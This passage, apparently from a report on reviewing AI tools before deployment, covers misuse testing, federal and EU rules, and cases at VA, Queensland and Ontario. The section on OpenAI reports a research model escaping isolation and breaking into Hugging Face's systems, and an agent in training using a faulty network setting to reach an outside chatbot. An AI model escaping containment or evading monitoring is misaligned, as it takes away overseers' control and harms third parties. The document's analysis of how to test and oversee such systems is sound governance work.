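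These rules can be harsh on people whose credentials are stolen. Northeastern University's *Appropriate Use of Computer and Network Resources* makes users responsible for all use under their ID and forbids them to share access tokens. Read literally, this would make the doctoral student answerable for everything the thief requested. The student should probably take some training, but being careless with a key is a different offence from asking a model for malware, and investigators can usually tell the two apart by the time, location and volume of the requests in the log.

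Caltech's standards provide no way to appeal. Staff and students may be able to use the general disciplinary procedures, but those can take weeks, and a student who loses access to the assistant during a course that requires it needs an answer within days. A fair process would tell the user which rule they had allegedly broken and on what evidence, and let someone outside the security team decide. The user should keep access until that decision unless there is an immediate danger, because a single filter alarm is weak evidence.

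The user may also have the best evidence. Harvard's rules allow a person to consent to a search of their own account after being told clearly what the search is for and how far it extends. A toxicologist facing suspension could let a reviewer see only the flagged conversations. But consent given under threat of discipline is not entirely free, so refusing should not count against the user.

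## What a safety review checks before launch

A reviewer could catch some of these problems before launch, such as a key with too many permissions or an assistant that nobody knows how to switch off. A safety review covers the system's purpose, users, data, and model, and the tools the model can call. Suppose a university's financial aid office wants an assistant that answers students' questions about grants, looks up their files, and books meetings with advisers.

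| What reviewers establish | In this example | Consequence for the review |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Explaining grants and appeals | Ranking applicants later would need a new review |
| Users | All students and the office's staff | Reviewers must test what one student can learn about another |
| Data | Published rules and students' files | Privacy law applies to the files |
| Model | A cloud model behind the university's interface | Test results hold only for the version tested |
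| Tools | Document search and a calendar | Hidden instructions could trigger a search or a booking |

The reviewers can then approve the launch, attach conditions, send the system back for fixes or reject it. Attaching conditions is often the most useful option. For example, the office might launch the assistant without calendar access and add it once the assistant has passed tests with hidden instructions. Each condition needs an owner and a deadline, because people will be reluctant to withdraw a popular assistant over an unfinished task.

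### Caltech's seven stages

Caltech's standards divide the life of a system into seven stages:

1. **Intake and classification.** The project team tells IMSS what it wants to do and what class of data it will use.
2. **Design review.** Reviewers compare the planned architecture with the standards and check export controls if they apply.
3. **Build.** The team makes a prototype in a research account with the required basic protections.
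4. **Security gate.** Reviewers examine the system's security and permissions, scan the files that configure its cloud infrastructure, and consider a threat model, which sets out who might attack the system and how. If its tools are exposed to the internet, testers also try to break in.
5. **Production cutover.** The team replaces the passwords and keys it used during development, writes procedures for normal running and emergencies, and sets up monitoring.
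6. **Operations.** Staff review keys and access every month, watch costs, and check for drift, meaning gradual changes in how the system performs.
7. **Decommissioning.** The team disposes of the system's files securely and attests that it has deleted the data.

The security gate is the stage that can stop a launch, but Caltech sets no threshold for passing it. Caltech also doesn't say who decides, although its list of responsibilities has data owners approve uses and the technology leadership approve exceptions. A project team under pressure could therefore treat an unfavourable review as advice. Caltech also requires a security risk assessment by IMSS before production use, and a privacy review where applicable, but states no threshold for either.

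Only one of the nine items on the launch checklist, the one on filters, mentions a test. The other eight concern settings, paperwork or whether logging works, so a system could meet them all and still write a convincing phishing message for any student who asked.

### What reviewers ask at Illinois

The University of Illinois' *Cybersecurity, Large Language Model (LLM) Code Review Discussion Questions*, updated in July 2026, sets out the questions that the university's security staff usually begin by discussing with senior developers when a team requests a review. The questions follow a list of ten common risks from OWASP, a non-profit organisation that works on software security. The table paraphrases five of the questions and adds the kind of answer that should worry a reviewer of the financial aid assistant.

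| Question | Worrying answer |
|---|---|
| How do you detect prompt injection? | "We told the model to ignore it." |
| How do you enforce access rules when the model uses outside data? | "The model knows what is confidential." |
| What dangerous actions can the model take? | "It only books meetings", from a team that hasn't checked the calendar's other functions |
| Which unauthorised actions do you test before each release? | "We tested them before the first one." |
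| Who reviews the logs of sensitive actions, and when? | "We would look if somebody complained." |

The questions are good at exposing things a team has not thought about. But Illinois does not publish which answers would pass, and a developer can confidently describe a protection that doesn't work, so reviewers should ask to see it working. Most of the questions also concern attacks on the system or mistakes by it, and few would reveal how an authorised student could deliberately misuse it.

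Illinois also recommends requiring human approval for all actions to limit what agents can do, but this advice is doubtful because it would probably lead to approval fatigue.

### Testing for misuse

A misuse test starts with who might misuse the system and what they would want from it. With the financial aid assistant, one student might try to read a flatmate's appeal, and another might ask it to write a fake message from the office requesting bank details. An outsider might hide instructions in a form that a student uploads. The university can find more cases in the logs of similar services. These cases are more informative than a standard set of shocking prompts, which few students would send and a filter may easily block.

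The testers need to define a failure before they start. "The assistant reveals private information" is too vague, because two testers may disagree about whether a hint counts. "The answer contains any fact found only in another student's file" is easier to apply. When testing an agent, the testers should also check its actions, since it can book a meeting or send a file and then write a harmless answer.

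Reviewers should test the finished service, with its real login, filters, search and tools, because testing the model alone can overstate or understate the risk. A model that would readily reveal a flatmate's file cannot do so if the search never returns the file. But faulty software can undo a good filter, as it did with Anthropic's prototype. The test accounts should have the same permissions as ordinary users, and the files should be fictitious.

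Each misuse case needs a legitimate counterpart. Testers could ask for a fake message and also ask how to recognise one, or try to read a flatmate's appeal and also ask about their own. They then record both the misuse that got through and the legitimate work that the system blocked. If they recorded only the misuse, the team could pass the review by making the assistant refuse almost everything about money.

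The university should also set the pass mark before anyone sees the results. It might require that none of 300 attempts to extract another student's data succeed, and that the system block no more than three of 300 legitimate questions. If it sets these limits afterwards, a team that has already announced a launch date will be tempted to accept whatever the system scored.

### What 300 clean attempts establish

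Suppose that none of the 300 misuse attempts succeeds. The true success rate may still be above zero, because the testers may have been lucky. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that none of them does is

(1 − p)³⁰⁰.

The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099.

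The test therefore supports the claim that fewer than about 1% of such attempts succeed. If none of n attempts succeeds, the upper bound on the success rate is roughly 3/n.

| Attempts, none successful | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 6,000 | 0.05% |

Whether 1% is good enough depends on how often people try to misuse the system. On the imaginary campus with 50 attempts a week, it would mean about one success every two weeks. The same result is much less reassuring for legitimate work, because a system that blocks none of 300 harmless prompts could still have a false positive rate of 1%, or about 5,000 wrongly blocked prompts a week. Showing that the rate is below 0.05% would take about 6,000 harmless prompts without a single block, though these are easier to collect than good attacks.

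The attempts also have to be independent. Thirty scenarios repeated ten times each make 300 attempts, but if the system handles a scenario well once, it will probably do so again. The 300 attempts then provide little more evidence about new scenarios than 30 would, and the bound is closer to 10%.

Repeating the whole test until the system passes also makes the bound on its failure rate unreliable. A system that fails to block 1% of misuse attempts has about a 5% chance of passing a 300-prompt test that allows no failures. With ten tries, each using fresh prompts, the chance of passing at least once rises to about 40%. Reusing the same prompts is worse, because the team can fix the system's responses to those prompts and leave it vulnerable to similar ones. The university should therefore record every run and keep some test cases that the developers never see.

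The assumption is even less accurate for a determined attacker. The calculation treats each attempt as independent, with the same chance of success, but a person who gets a refusal changes the next request in response. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, three unrelated questions would have recovered about 10% of the hidden facts, but three that each built on the last reply recovered almost half. An attacker can also keep using a method once it works, or post it for others to copy. A system could therefore pass all 300 fixed attempts and still fail every time for anyone who knows the right wording.

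A university also needs skilled testers who can adapt their attacks, and it should report how much effort the system withstood, for example, "Four people spent ten hours each and found no way to read another student's file." This result depends on how good the testers were and doesn't put an upper bound on the failure rate. If the assistant can reach patient records or make payments, this part of the test deserves most of the budget.

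### Short checks and full reviews

Most institutions would do better to sort proposed tools by how much harm they could do than to give every one a full review. A university can't spend forty hours attacking every chatbot that a department wants to try. If it demands a full review for everything, a long queue will form and people will use unapproved tools while they wait.

A short check of the contract, the settings and who is responsible could be enough for an assistant that searches the public library catalogue. An assistant that looks up students' files needs tests of its permissions and filters. A system that ranks scholarship applicants needs a full review, including a check that the rankings are fair, even if it has no tools and only a few users. Technical complexity is a poor guide to how much review a system needs, since a very simple program can decide who gets a grant.

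The team that wants to launch a system usually fills in the form that determines the level of review, and it has a reason to describe the system as low-risk. Someone outside the team should therefore check a sample of these forms. The university should also reassess the level of review when a system gains a tool, a more sensitive class of data, a new group of users or a new purpose.

### The US federal rule

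The US government sorts its own systems in a similar way. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025) is a memorandum (M-25-21) issued on 3 April 2025 by the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies. It binds agencies such as the Department of Veterans Affairs but not universities, though they can borrow from it.

Under the memorandum, a use of AI is "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on certain interests, including civil rights, health and safety, and access to education, housing or employment. A use can still be high-impact when a person makes the final decision. By this test, a program that only explains the rules for scholarship applications would not be high-impact, but one whose rankings largely determine who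 gets a scholarship would be, even if a committee signed every award.

Before a high-impact use begins, an agency must test the system under realistic conditions and prepare a plan to reduce the risks. If it can't inspect the model, it can send requests and study the answers, or give the vendor test data and get the results. A university with a licensed chat product could do the same.

The agency must also complete a written impact assessment covering the purpose, the data, the expected benefits and costs, the effects on privacy and civil rights, and a schedule for reassessment. A reviewer inside the agency who did not help develop the system looks for gaps. The official who accepts the risk receives the reviewer's comments and signs the assessment. The reviewer has no veto, but the official can't later claim not to have known about the objections. Caltech's security gate would be stronger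 if it required a similar signature.

After launch, the agency must monitor the system, train its operators and provide suitable human oversight. People affected by a decision must be able to get a timely human review and, where appropriate, an appeal.

Two exceptions let agencies launch without meeting every requirement. A pilot is exempt if it is limited in scale and duration and the agency's chief AI officer certifies it. The agency must still apply the required practices where practicable, and people should be able to opt out where possible. The memorandum sets no maximum size or length, so an agency could describe a large launch as "limited". The chief AI officer can also waive a requirement if meeting it would increase the overall risk or seriously impede critical operations. The officer must justify the waiver in writing, report it to OMB within 30 days and certify each year that it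 is still valid. The agency must normally publish a summary of the waiver.

OMB gave agencies 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to document that they were following these practices. An agency must safely stop any high-impact use that doesn't comply.

### Educational uses under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act applies to universities as well as government bodies and companies, but its main requirements for AI systems used in education haven't taken effect yet. Annex III lists four educational uses that can make a system "high-risk": deciding admission, evaluating what students have learned, assessing what level of education a person should receive, and detecting cheating during tests. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) points out that not every AI system in the sectors Annex III covers is high-risk. A chatbot that ranks applicants for admission would normally be high-risk, while one that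 explains the admission rules probably would not.

These duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, moved the date to 2 December 2027. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), difficulties with technical standards partly caused the delay. The postponed duties include risk management, obligations for organisations that use a system, and an assessment of the system's effects on fundamental rights, according to a list on agentliability-eu.pages.dev from before the amendment passed.

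A system already on the market on 2 December 2027 is exempt from the new requirements unless somebody substantially modifies it afterwards. This gives suppliers a reason to launch before the deadline and change little after it. Suppliers and users of systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. That date will presumably matter to many state universities.

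Since 2 February 2025 the EU AI Act has prohibited systems that infer people's emotions in education or at work, except for medical or safety reasons. A university therefore can't use AI to judge from students' faces whether they are bored. Since 2 December 2026 the Act has also banned systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. According to Orrick, this ban covers systems built for that purpose and systems whose lack of reasonable and effective safeguards makes such output foreseeable and reproducible. Misuse testing is therefore useful legal evidence for a university that offers an image generator in Europe.

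A European university that plans to use AI in admissions would be wise to start its full review now, though it could wait until late 2027. The applicants it ranks next spring face the same risk of an unfair decision as those it ranks in 2028.

### Staged review at OpenAI

AI laboratories face a version of this problem before customers do, because their own staff use new models first. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes three stages: research, use by staff, and release to the public. A model must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage, and the review covers both the model and its safeguards, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

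| Stage | Where the model works | Main protections | Checks before this stage or during it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Isolated environments | Isolation and monitoring | OpenAI's strongest models keep trying to break out |
| Staff use | Outside isolation, on company work | The model's own training, classifiers and monitoring | Tests of whether the model evades restrictions and how easily staff can monitor it |
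| Public release | With individuals and organisations | The model's own training, classifiers and later investigation | More safety tests, automated attacks and a published report; outside testers for the most capable models |

OpenAI tightened these requirements after a research model escaped its isolation in July 2026 and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In a second failure, on 20 September, an agent in training used a faulty network setting to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, but the work continued for two and a half hours before staff stopped it. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. It now has a central control that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. Because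 the September delay came after the alarm, reviewers have good reason to test the shutdown procedure as well as the detector.

Other institutions can learn the most from how OpenAI handles the move to staff use. OpenAI treats this move as a major change in risk because the model can then reach the internet and the company's internal messages, source code and infrastructure. Before allowing it, OpenAI replays records of earlier programming work to see how the new model behaves. It also installs the same classifiers against cyberattacks and biological weapons that it uses for the public. Alerts from staff use then feed into the review before release.

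This account of the process comes from OpenAI, which also decides whether a model passes. An internal safety group may check the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. For training, the company wants to go further and write safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments about a system's risks. The aviation and nuclear power industries already use them. But OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making them equally rigorous for AI will be hard.

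A university could stage the financial aid assistant in the same way, first with fictitious files, then with the office's staff, and finally with students. A staff pilot that connects the assistant to real files and calendars already exposes students' data, though many institutions treat the pilot as safe and leave the real review until afterward. The university should therefore test the assistant's permissions and its handling of hidden instructions before the pilot starts. It can test the assistant on what students might ask later, before giving students access.

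## When deployment runs ahead of safety review

According to the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026), the share of organisations with a process for assessing the security of AI tools before deployment rose from 37% in 2025 to 64% in 2026. In the 2026 survey, 40% reviewed their tools periodically, 24% did so only once, and roughly a third still had no process.

These figures show how many organisations have a review process, so one with a form and a committee counts towards the 64% even if half its tools went live while awaiting review. The question was also about security, so a yes doesn't mean that anyone checked for harmful use or wrong answers.

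### What the figures count

An institution that reports having a review process, in a survey like the World Economic Forum's, may still approve products that have not met its requirements. Supply Ontario, the Canadian province's purchasing agency, invited bids for AI scribes, which listen to medical appointments and draft the notes. It required bidders to submit threat and privacy assessments. Five of the 20 vendors it approved had not submitted them, according to the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026), and 11 had supplied no outside audit report or security certificate. Evaluators had found errors in the notes from most of the approved systems, including invented content, but accuracy counted for only 4% of the maximum score.

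The closest thing to data on timing comes from US federal agencies, which publish inventories of the AI they use. OMB memo M-25-21 requires them to test high-impact uses before deployment. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that more than 85% of the high-impact uses deployed in 2025 lacked some of the required information about reducing risks. Some of these uses may still have been tested before deployment, because the figure includes any use with even one item missing, and an agency may have done the work without recording it.

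AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* breaks the same inventory down by safeguard for all 445 high-impact systems, including those not yet deployed. Agencies reported that testing before deployment was established for 45 systems and in progress for 82, and they gave no answer for the other 318. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) has 215 of the 445 systems. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports that the department added the risk management fields only in a later version of its inventory. If the count uses the earlier version, the VA could account for two-thirds of the missing answers.

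Some agencies may also not know how to run the tests. Biometric Update's *GAO warns federal AI procurement is repeating the same mistakes* reports that the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that agencies struggled with early testing because AI systems vary so much and are hard to assess.

Surveys from companies that sell AI or security services give more dramatic figures, and deserve less weight. Pogorelec's *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (2026) describes a survey, apparently by the consultancy Avanade, of 3,600 decision-makers at companies with revenue above $500 million. Among companies that had deployed or expanded AI quickly, 46% reported security, privacy or compliance problems, and 25% reported a loss of visibility or control. Without the same figures for companies that moved slowly, nobody can tell whether speed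 caused the problems. Trend Micro, which sells security software, reports in *Organizations Overlook AI Risk as Governance Fails to Keep Up* (2026) that 31% of organisations said they could not properly observe or audit their AI agents.

### Chat tools at the Department of Veterans Affairs

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) runs a national health service for veterans. It allows staff to enter patient information into two general chat tools it provides, Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat and VA GPT, which it built itself. A doctor can paste in the details of a visit, ask for a note and copy the result into the patient's record. VA GPT had nearly 100,000 users in September 2025, according to *VA watchdog issues warning on AI use by medical staff* (Nieberg, 2026).

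The independent inspector general of the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) began a review in October 2025 and thought the early findings serious enough to publish before the review was complete. *Review of VHA's Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (VA Office of Inspector General, 15 January 2026) found that the officials in charge of AI had put the chat tools into clinical use without coordinating with the National Center for Patient Safety, VA's specialists in medical error. VA's health service had no formal way to identify, track or resolve the risks of generative AI. Its work on these risks depended on an informal collaboration between the chief AI officer and the acting director of an institute with three staff.

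The VA Office of Inspector General followed with its full report, *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026), on 11 June. The report explains why the stricter federal rules did not apply to the chat tools. VA had to test and monitor Ambient AI Scribe, which it was also piloting, because it classed the scribe as high-impact, but it did not class the chat tools that way.

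Clinicians nonetheless used the chat tools for similar work. Two employees had built an application where colleagues could share prompts, and the inspectors found 135 there. They classified 79 as clinical: 56 for writing clinical notes, 17 for summaries and six for other purposes. VA did not check these prompts or their output. The sample contains only what enthusiasts chose to share, so it can't show what proportion of all use was clinical, and VA had no way to measure that.

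The VA's AI leaders compared the chat tools to search engines and emphasised the user's responsibility. The inspectors called the comparison "flawed" because a search engine finds existing pages, while a chat tool writes new text, such as an entry in a patient's record. Their objection is sound, since a reader can see where a search result came from but can't tell from a finished note which sentence the model invented.

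The inspectors cite a study of AI-written clinical documentation in which the model hallucinated, or presented false material as fact, at a rate of 1.5%. The researchers considered 44% of these hallucinations serious enough to affect diagnosis or treatment if uncorrected. The model also left out 3.5% of relevant sentences, and 17% of those omissions were serious. Multiplying these figures gives rates of about 0.7% for serious hallucinations and 0.6% for serious omissions. The study tested a different system, so these are not VA's error rates, but even much lower rates would matter in a health service of this size.

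One AI leader told the inspectors that the federal guidance was to "push risk management down to the lowest reasonable level". That is a fair reading of M-25-21's instruction to remove unnecessary bureaucracy, but the leader apparently neglected the memo's requirement that agencies manage risks in proportion to how serious they are.

#### No reports of harm, and no good way to report it

VA staff file about 180,000 reports of medical errors and near misses a year in a system shared with the Defense Department. The inspectors searched it for mentions of AI and found none. This is very weak evidence that the tools were safe. The system had no category for AI, so a safety manager dealing with a wrong dose might record the dose and never mention that a chatbot had drafted the note. The patient safety centre had asked for an AI category in 2025 but got no decision. Patients' records also didn't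 show which notes a model had helped to write.

Neither of the inspector general's publications identifies a patient harmed by the tools. The case also concerns unsafe use by clinicians acting in good faith. Their employer had given them the tools, but nobody had tested the tools on the work they were doing. A filter against harmful requests would not have helped, because asking for a summary of a patient's history breaks no rule.

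During the inspection, neither tool could search the web, so their information was out of date. VA has since reported that web search is switched on in Copilot Chat. This should help with outdated answers, but it also brings text written by strangers into a tool that handles patient information. The inspectors' findings don't cover this change.

#### The recommendations and VA's response

The inspector general made three recommendations:

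1. Define which clinical uses of general chat tools are permitted, who oversees them and how to reduce the risks.
2. Evaluate whether the safeguards for Ambient AI Scribe should also apply to the chat tools.
3. Include AI risks in the existing patient safety programmes, and train staff to recognise and report problems.

The under secretary for health agreed with the second and third recommendations, and "in principle" with the first. VA has since given the patient safety centre a seat on the committee that assesses AI, and the centre plans to add an AI category to the reporting system. VA also promised guidance that will require performance tests before deployment, continued monitoring, and penalties for inappropriate use. The target date for all three is April 2027, fifteen months after the first warning. The response doesn't include suspending clinical use of the chat tools in the meantime.

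In spring 2026, between the warning and the full report, VA told FedScoop that it had complied with the federal rule and had filled in the required information for its 90 deployed high-impact uses. This statement and the inspectors' findings can both be true, because the rule applies only to uses that VA itself has classified as high-impact. Nextgov's *VA's AI chatbots not designated high-impact, despite clinical use, watchdog says* reports that VA's inventory had a category for uses presumed high-impact that turned out not to be, but VA left that category empty.

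A university can make the same mistake by classifying a general assistant according to its intended purpose. If it approves a chatbot for drafting and summarising, it should review how people are using the chatbot after a few months. A collection of shared prompts is an easy place to start.

The inspectors also showed that stricter controls are workable, at least for a small team. When they themselves used Copilot Chat to go through interview transcripts and documents, they relied on standard prompts that colleagues had reviewed, and they checked the results against the originals.

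### A chatbot older than the rules

The Australian state of Queensland launched its own assistant, QChat, for public servants in February 2024. Seven months later, it introduced a policy requiring every agency to assess the ethical risks of each AI system it used. A year later, the Queensland Audit Office's *Managing the ethical risks of artificial intelligence* (2025) found that the transport department still had not carried out a dedicated assessment of QChat or set up any monitoring of its use.

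Everingham reports in *QChat AI tool deployed without proper safeguards* that nearly 19,000 people, including over 3,000 in the transport department, had held more than 383,000 conversations with QChat. Microsoft's filters blocked harmful content, and central instructions controlled the assistant's tone. But the department had not delivered the monitoring, training and breach procedure that an internal security assessment had recommended in 2024.

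The same department handled another AI system better. The system uses cameras and image recognition to detect drivers holding a phone or not wearing a seatbelt. It also lacked a full ethical assessment, but it had its own governance, and people reviewed possible offences. One likely reason is that wrong fines anger drivers, while a misleading summary may go unnoticed.

The department accepted the auditors' recommendations. It promised monitoring by the end of 2025 and a training campaign by September 2026, more than two and a half years after QChat's launch.

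### The case for speed

The strongest reason to launch early is that people without an approved tool may use an unapproved one. More than half of the employees in EDUCAUSE's survey had used AI tools at work that their institution did not provide. In the survey Pogorelec describes, a manager at a Canadian healthcare company admitted uploading company information to a personal AI app despite knowing the risk, because "blocking access doesn't work".

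Delay also means losing the time a tool would save. VA estimated that VA GPT saves each user two to three hours a week. If that is right, a 12-week pause for 100,000 users would lose 2.4 to 3.6 million hours, although staff often overestimate how much time a new tool saves them. David Shulkin, a former VA secretary who now advises healthcare companies on technology, told Nieberg that the inspector general's warning was appropriate but no reason for the department to slow down.

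In an earlier GAO study, officials at 10 of 12 federal agencies said that existing federal policy, such as data privacy rules, could obstruct their adoption of generative AI. Brookings also lists risk aversion among the things that hold agencies back. A government can therefore be too slow with some tools and too hasty with others. VA, for example, rushed a chat tool but was careful with a scribe that did similar work.

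However, a launch only reduces shadow AI if people switch to the new tool, and Ontario's experience is discouraging. In October 2024, the province opened Copilot Chat, its only approved generative AI site, to all 55,000 of its public servants. The Auditor General of Ontario found that between 22 April and 18 August 2025, Copilot Chat accounted for about 6% of their use of generative AI sites, and other popular sites for 94%. About 12,000 staff visited some 400 AI websites, and Microsoft's security software scored 244 of them five or less out of ten.

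Ontario had done little to get staff to switch to Copilot Chat. It had not blocked most of the unsafe sites or set a target for Copilot Chat's use, and only 3% of staff had taken its optional course on responsible use. Some visits were unrelated to work, so the 94% overstates how much government business went to outside tools. It still suggests that providing an approved tool may not be enough to stop staff from using others.

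### The case for waiting

A launch also exposes people who would not otherwise have used AI. Many staff will try a tool because it appeared on their computer with their employer's name on it.

Approval can also make each incident worse. A careful clinician would hesitate to paste a patient's history into a public chatbot but has no reason to hesitate with a tool the employer has authorised for patient information. If the tool is also connected to the institution's files and its permissions are faulty, it can reveal documents to every user at once, including ones nobody pasted into it, whereas an outside chatbot can leak only what somebody gives it.

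A review has much less influence once thousands of people rely on the tool. An unfavourable finding before launch delays a project, but after launch it could take away something people use every day, so the reviewers may settle for a promise to make improvements later. VA's plan to complete its improvements by April 2027 while clinical use continues is one such promise.

### A twelve-week example

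Suppose a university has an assistant ready, and a proper safety review would take 12 weeks. If it waits, 4,000 people will use outside tools during that time, with 3 incidents per 10,000 user-weeks. (One person using a tool for one week is one user-week.) If it launches now, 9,000 people will use the new assistant, with 1 incident per 10,000 user-weeks, and 1,000 will stay with outside tools. The expected numbers of incidents are

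waiting: 4,000 × 12 × 3/10,000 = 14.4,

launching: 9,000 × 12 × 1/10,000 + 1,000 × 12 × 3/10,000 = 10.8 + 3.6 = 14.4.

The two choices come out exactly equal, although the new assistant is three times as safe per user. Launching moves 3,000 people to a safer tool but brings in 6,000 who were using nothing. If a is the incident rate on outside tools and b the rate on the new one, launching causes fewer incidents when

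9,000b < 3,000a, or b < a/3.

The result depends on how much safer the new tool is and how many of its users would otherwise have used something worse. The length of the review cancels out. The next table varies who uses which tool and keeps both incident rates the same.

| Choice | People on the new assistant | People on outside tools | Expected incidents in 12 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for the review | 0 | 4,000 | 14.4 |
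| Launch to everyone; 3,000 switch from outside tools | 9,000 | 1,000 | 14.4 |
| Launch to everyone; only 1,000 switch | 7,000 | 3,000 | 19.2 |
| Launch only to the 3,000 who would switch | 3,000 | 1,000 | 7.2 |

If people behave as they did in Ontario, the worst choice in the table is launching to everyone. The best is offering the assistant first to people who already use outside tools, which halves the number of incidents.

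The calculation counts all incidents as equally serious, which they probably aren't if the new assistant can reach student files. It also leaves out the work people get done with the assistant, which is a reason to launch early, and what happens after the 12 weeks. If the review found faults and fixing them halved the new tool's incident rate, that would prevent 18 incidents among 9,000 users over the other 40 weeks of the year, more than the total at stake during the wait. A university that launches first gets the same benefit if it still finishes the review. If it lets the review lapse, as Queensland's transport department did, it loses far more than it could have gained by launching 12 weeks early.

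Few institutions could work through this example with real numbers. The share of organisations that couldn't tell whether their employees used unapproved generative AI tools rose from 6.3% in 2025 to 17.6% in 2026, according to SecurityBuzz's *AvePoint Report Finds AI Adoption Outpacing Enterprise Oversight*. AvePoint sells software for managing such problems, but respondents gain little by admitting they don't know. Ontario knew which sites its staff visited but not what they uploaded. VA knew roughly how many people used VA GPT, but its reporting system could not identify the incidents.

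A university could get rough figures in a few weeks. Its network records show how many people visit external AI sites from campus, though not from home. It could use an anonymous survey to find out what they paste in. To count incidents, it could add one question to its existing data breach and complaint forms, asking whether an AI tool was involved.

### Staged launches

In a staged launch, the institution starts with a small group or a harmless task and expands after each set of checks, as OpenAI does with its own models. One reason to do this in the example is that the first group can be people who already take the larger risk. The institution could use the network records to choose which departments to begin with.

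There is little direct evidence that staged deployment reduces harm. A Deloitte survey found that companies succeeding with AI agents had begun with lower-risk uses and developed their controls before expanding. But Deloitte sells advice on such projects, and well-run companies might do better whatever order they chose. The survey also found that about 80% of organisations lacked mature controls for agents, so most were poorly equipped to stage a deployment. VA piloted its scribe with testing and monitoring, while the chat tools reached clinicians without either. This shows that a staged launch was feasible, but the inspectors did not compare error rates, so we don't know whether it was safer.

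A small pilot is also likely to miss rare incidents. If 300 people use the assistant for 12 weeks, they produce 3,600 user-weeks. At 1 incident per 10,000 user-weeks, the university should expect 0.36 incidents, and at 3 per 10,000 about 1.1. An assistant as risky as the outside tools would therefore have about a one-in-three chance of completing the pilot without an incident. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 per 10,000, the university would need about 30,000 user-weeks without an incident, or 2,500 people for 12 weeks.

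The pilot is better suited to finding frequent problems, such as confusing answers or a search that returns the wrong department's files. To find rare and serious ones, testers have to deliberately attack the system. A second stage with a few thousand users can then give a first estimate of the incident rate, if those users know how to report problems.

Each stage also needs a limit that somebody enforces. VA GPT began as a pilot, but nearly 100,000 people came to use it. A university could set a maximum number of users and have its login system refuse anyone beyond it, so that more people can join only if someone decides to raise the limit.

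### Approval with conditions and an end date

An institution can also approve a tool for a fixed period and extend the approval only if the team finishes certain work. For example, a university might approve an assistant for general questions until 30 June and let the approval lapse unless the team has shown by then that students can't access each other's files. If everyone is too busy to act, the tool stops running, whereas it would continue under an approval with no end date.

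By 3 April 2026, US federal agencies had to stop any high-impact use of AI that didn't comply with M-25-21. The deadline tested this idea on a large scale. FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done.

| Agency | Outcome around the deadline |
|---|---|
| Labor | Paused or ended any use that did not comply |
| Veterans Affairs | Filled in the required information for 90 uses; withdrew four from deployment or retired them |
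| State | Retired one use in its pilot phase; gave no information on appeals for the other two |
| NASA | Said its one high-impact use had proper protections, though the independent review was unfinished |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Reclassified a records system as not high-impact; its one deployed high-impact use still fell short |
| Energy | Reclassified two Copilot products at one laboratory as not high-impact |
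| Justice, Homeland Security and several others | Published no update |

The deadline made some agencies act, but it also gave them a reason to reclassify a use as no longer high-impact, because the requirements would then not apply. Some of these changes may have been correct, since Copilot can be harmless in one office and high-impact in another. The Department of Energy did not explain its decision to FedScoop. NASA and the Environmental Protection Agency appear to have kept a use running with some of the required work unfinished, so a deadline also needs someone to enforce it. A university should therefore make one person responsible for switching off a tool when its approval lapses, and let only someone outside the project lower the tool's risk level.

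Conditions can also put pressure on a supplier. In December 2024 SURF, the IT cooperative of Dutch education and research, advised against using Microsoft 365 Copilot for the time being (PONT Data&Privacy, *SURF advises against using Microsoft 365 Copilot for now*, 2024). SURF based its advice on a data protection impact assessment, which European law requires when processing personal data is likely to pose a high risk. The assessors had found four high risks.

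Long negotiations with Microsoft followed, according to PPC Land's *SURF downgrades Microsoft Copilot education risks to medium while privacy concerns persist*. Privacy Company, the consultancy that did the assessment, then repeated it and found no high risks, two medium ones and nine low ones. The medium risks were that Copilot's answers might contain inaccurate personal data and that Microsoft kept some usage data for 18 months under pseudonyms. Microsoft (2025) announced on 15 September that SURF and the Dutch government's purchasing office now advised "responsible adoption".

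This is good evidence that a refusal with stated conditions can improve a product, though Microsoft might have made some of the changes anyway. The process took nine months, and it is unclear what Dutch staff and students used in the meantime. SURF negotiated for a whole country's education sector, and a single university would have far less influence. Universities could have a similar effect by agreeing on one list of conditions and buying together.

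### Reviewing again after the supplier changes something

A supplier can change a tool after the institution has approved it. QChat reportedly moved to OpenAI's GPT-4o model in April 2025, before the transport department had assessed the earlier version. Copilot Chat at VA gained web search after the inspectors had collected their evidence. Jose Lugo's *DPIA for Microsoft 365 Copilot*, a guide on a personal website, says that Anthropic has processed some of Copilot's data since January 2026, and that this data falls outside Microsoft's commitment to keep European customers' data in Europe.

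The three changes call for different checks.

| Supplier's change | What could go wrong | Check before people rely on it |
|---|---|---|
| A new model | It refuses less, refuses more or makes different mistakes | Repeat the misuse tests and the legitimate requests |
| Web search or another new function | Hidden instructions get in, or private data gets out | Test planted text and outgoing connections |
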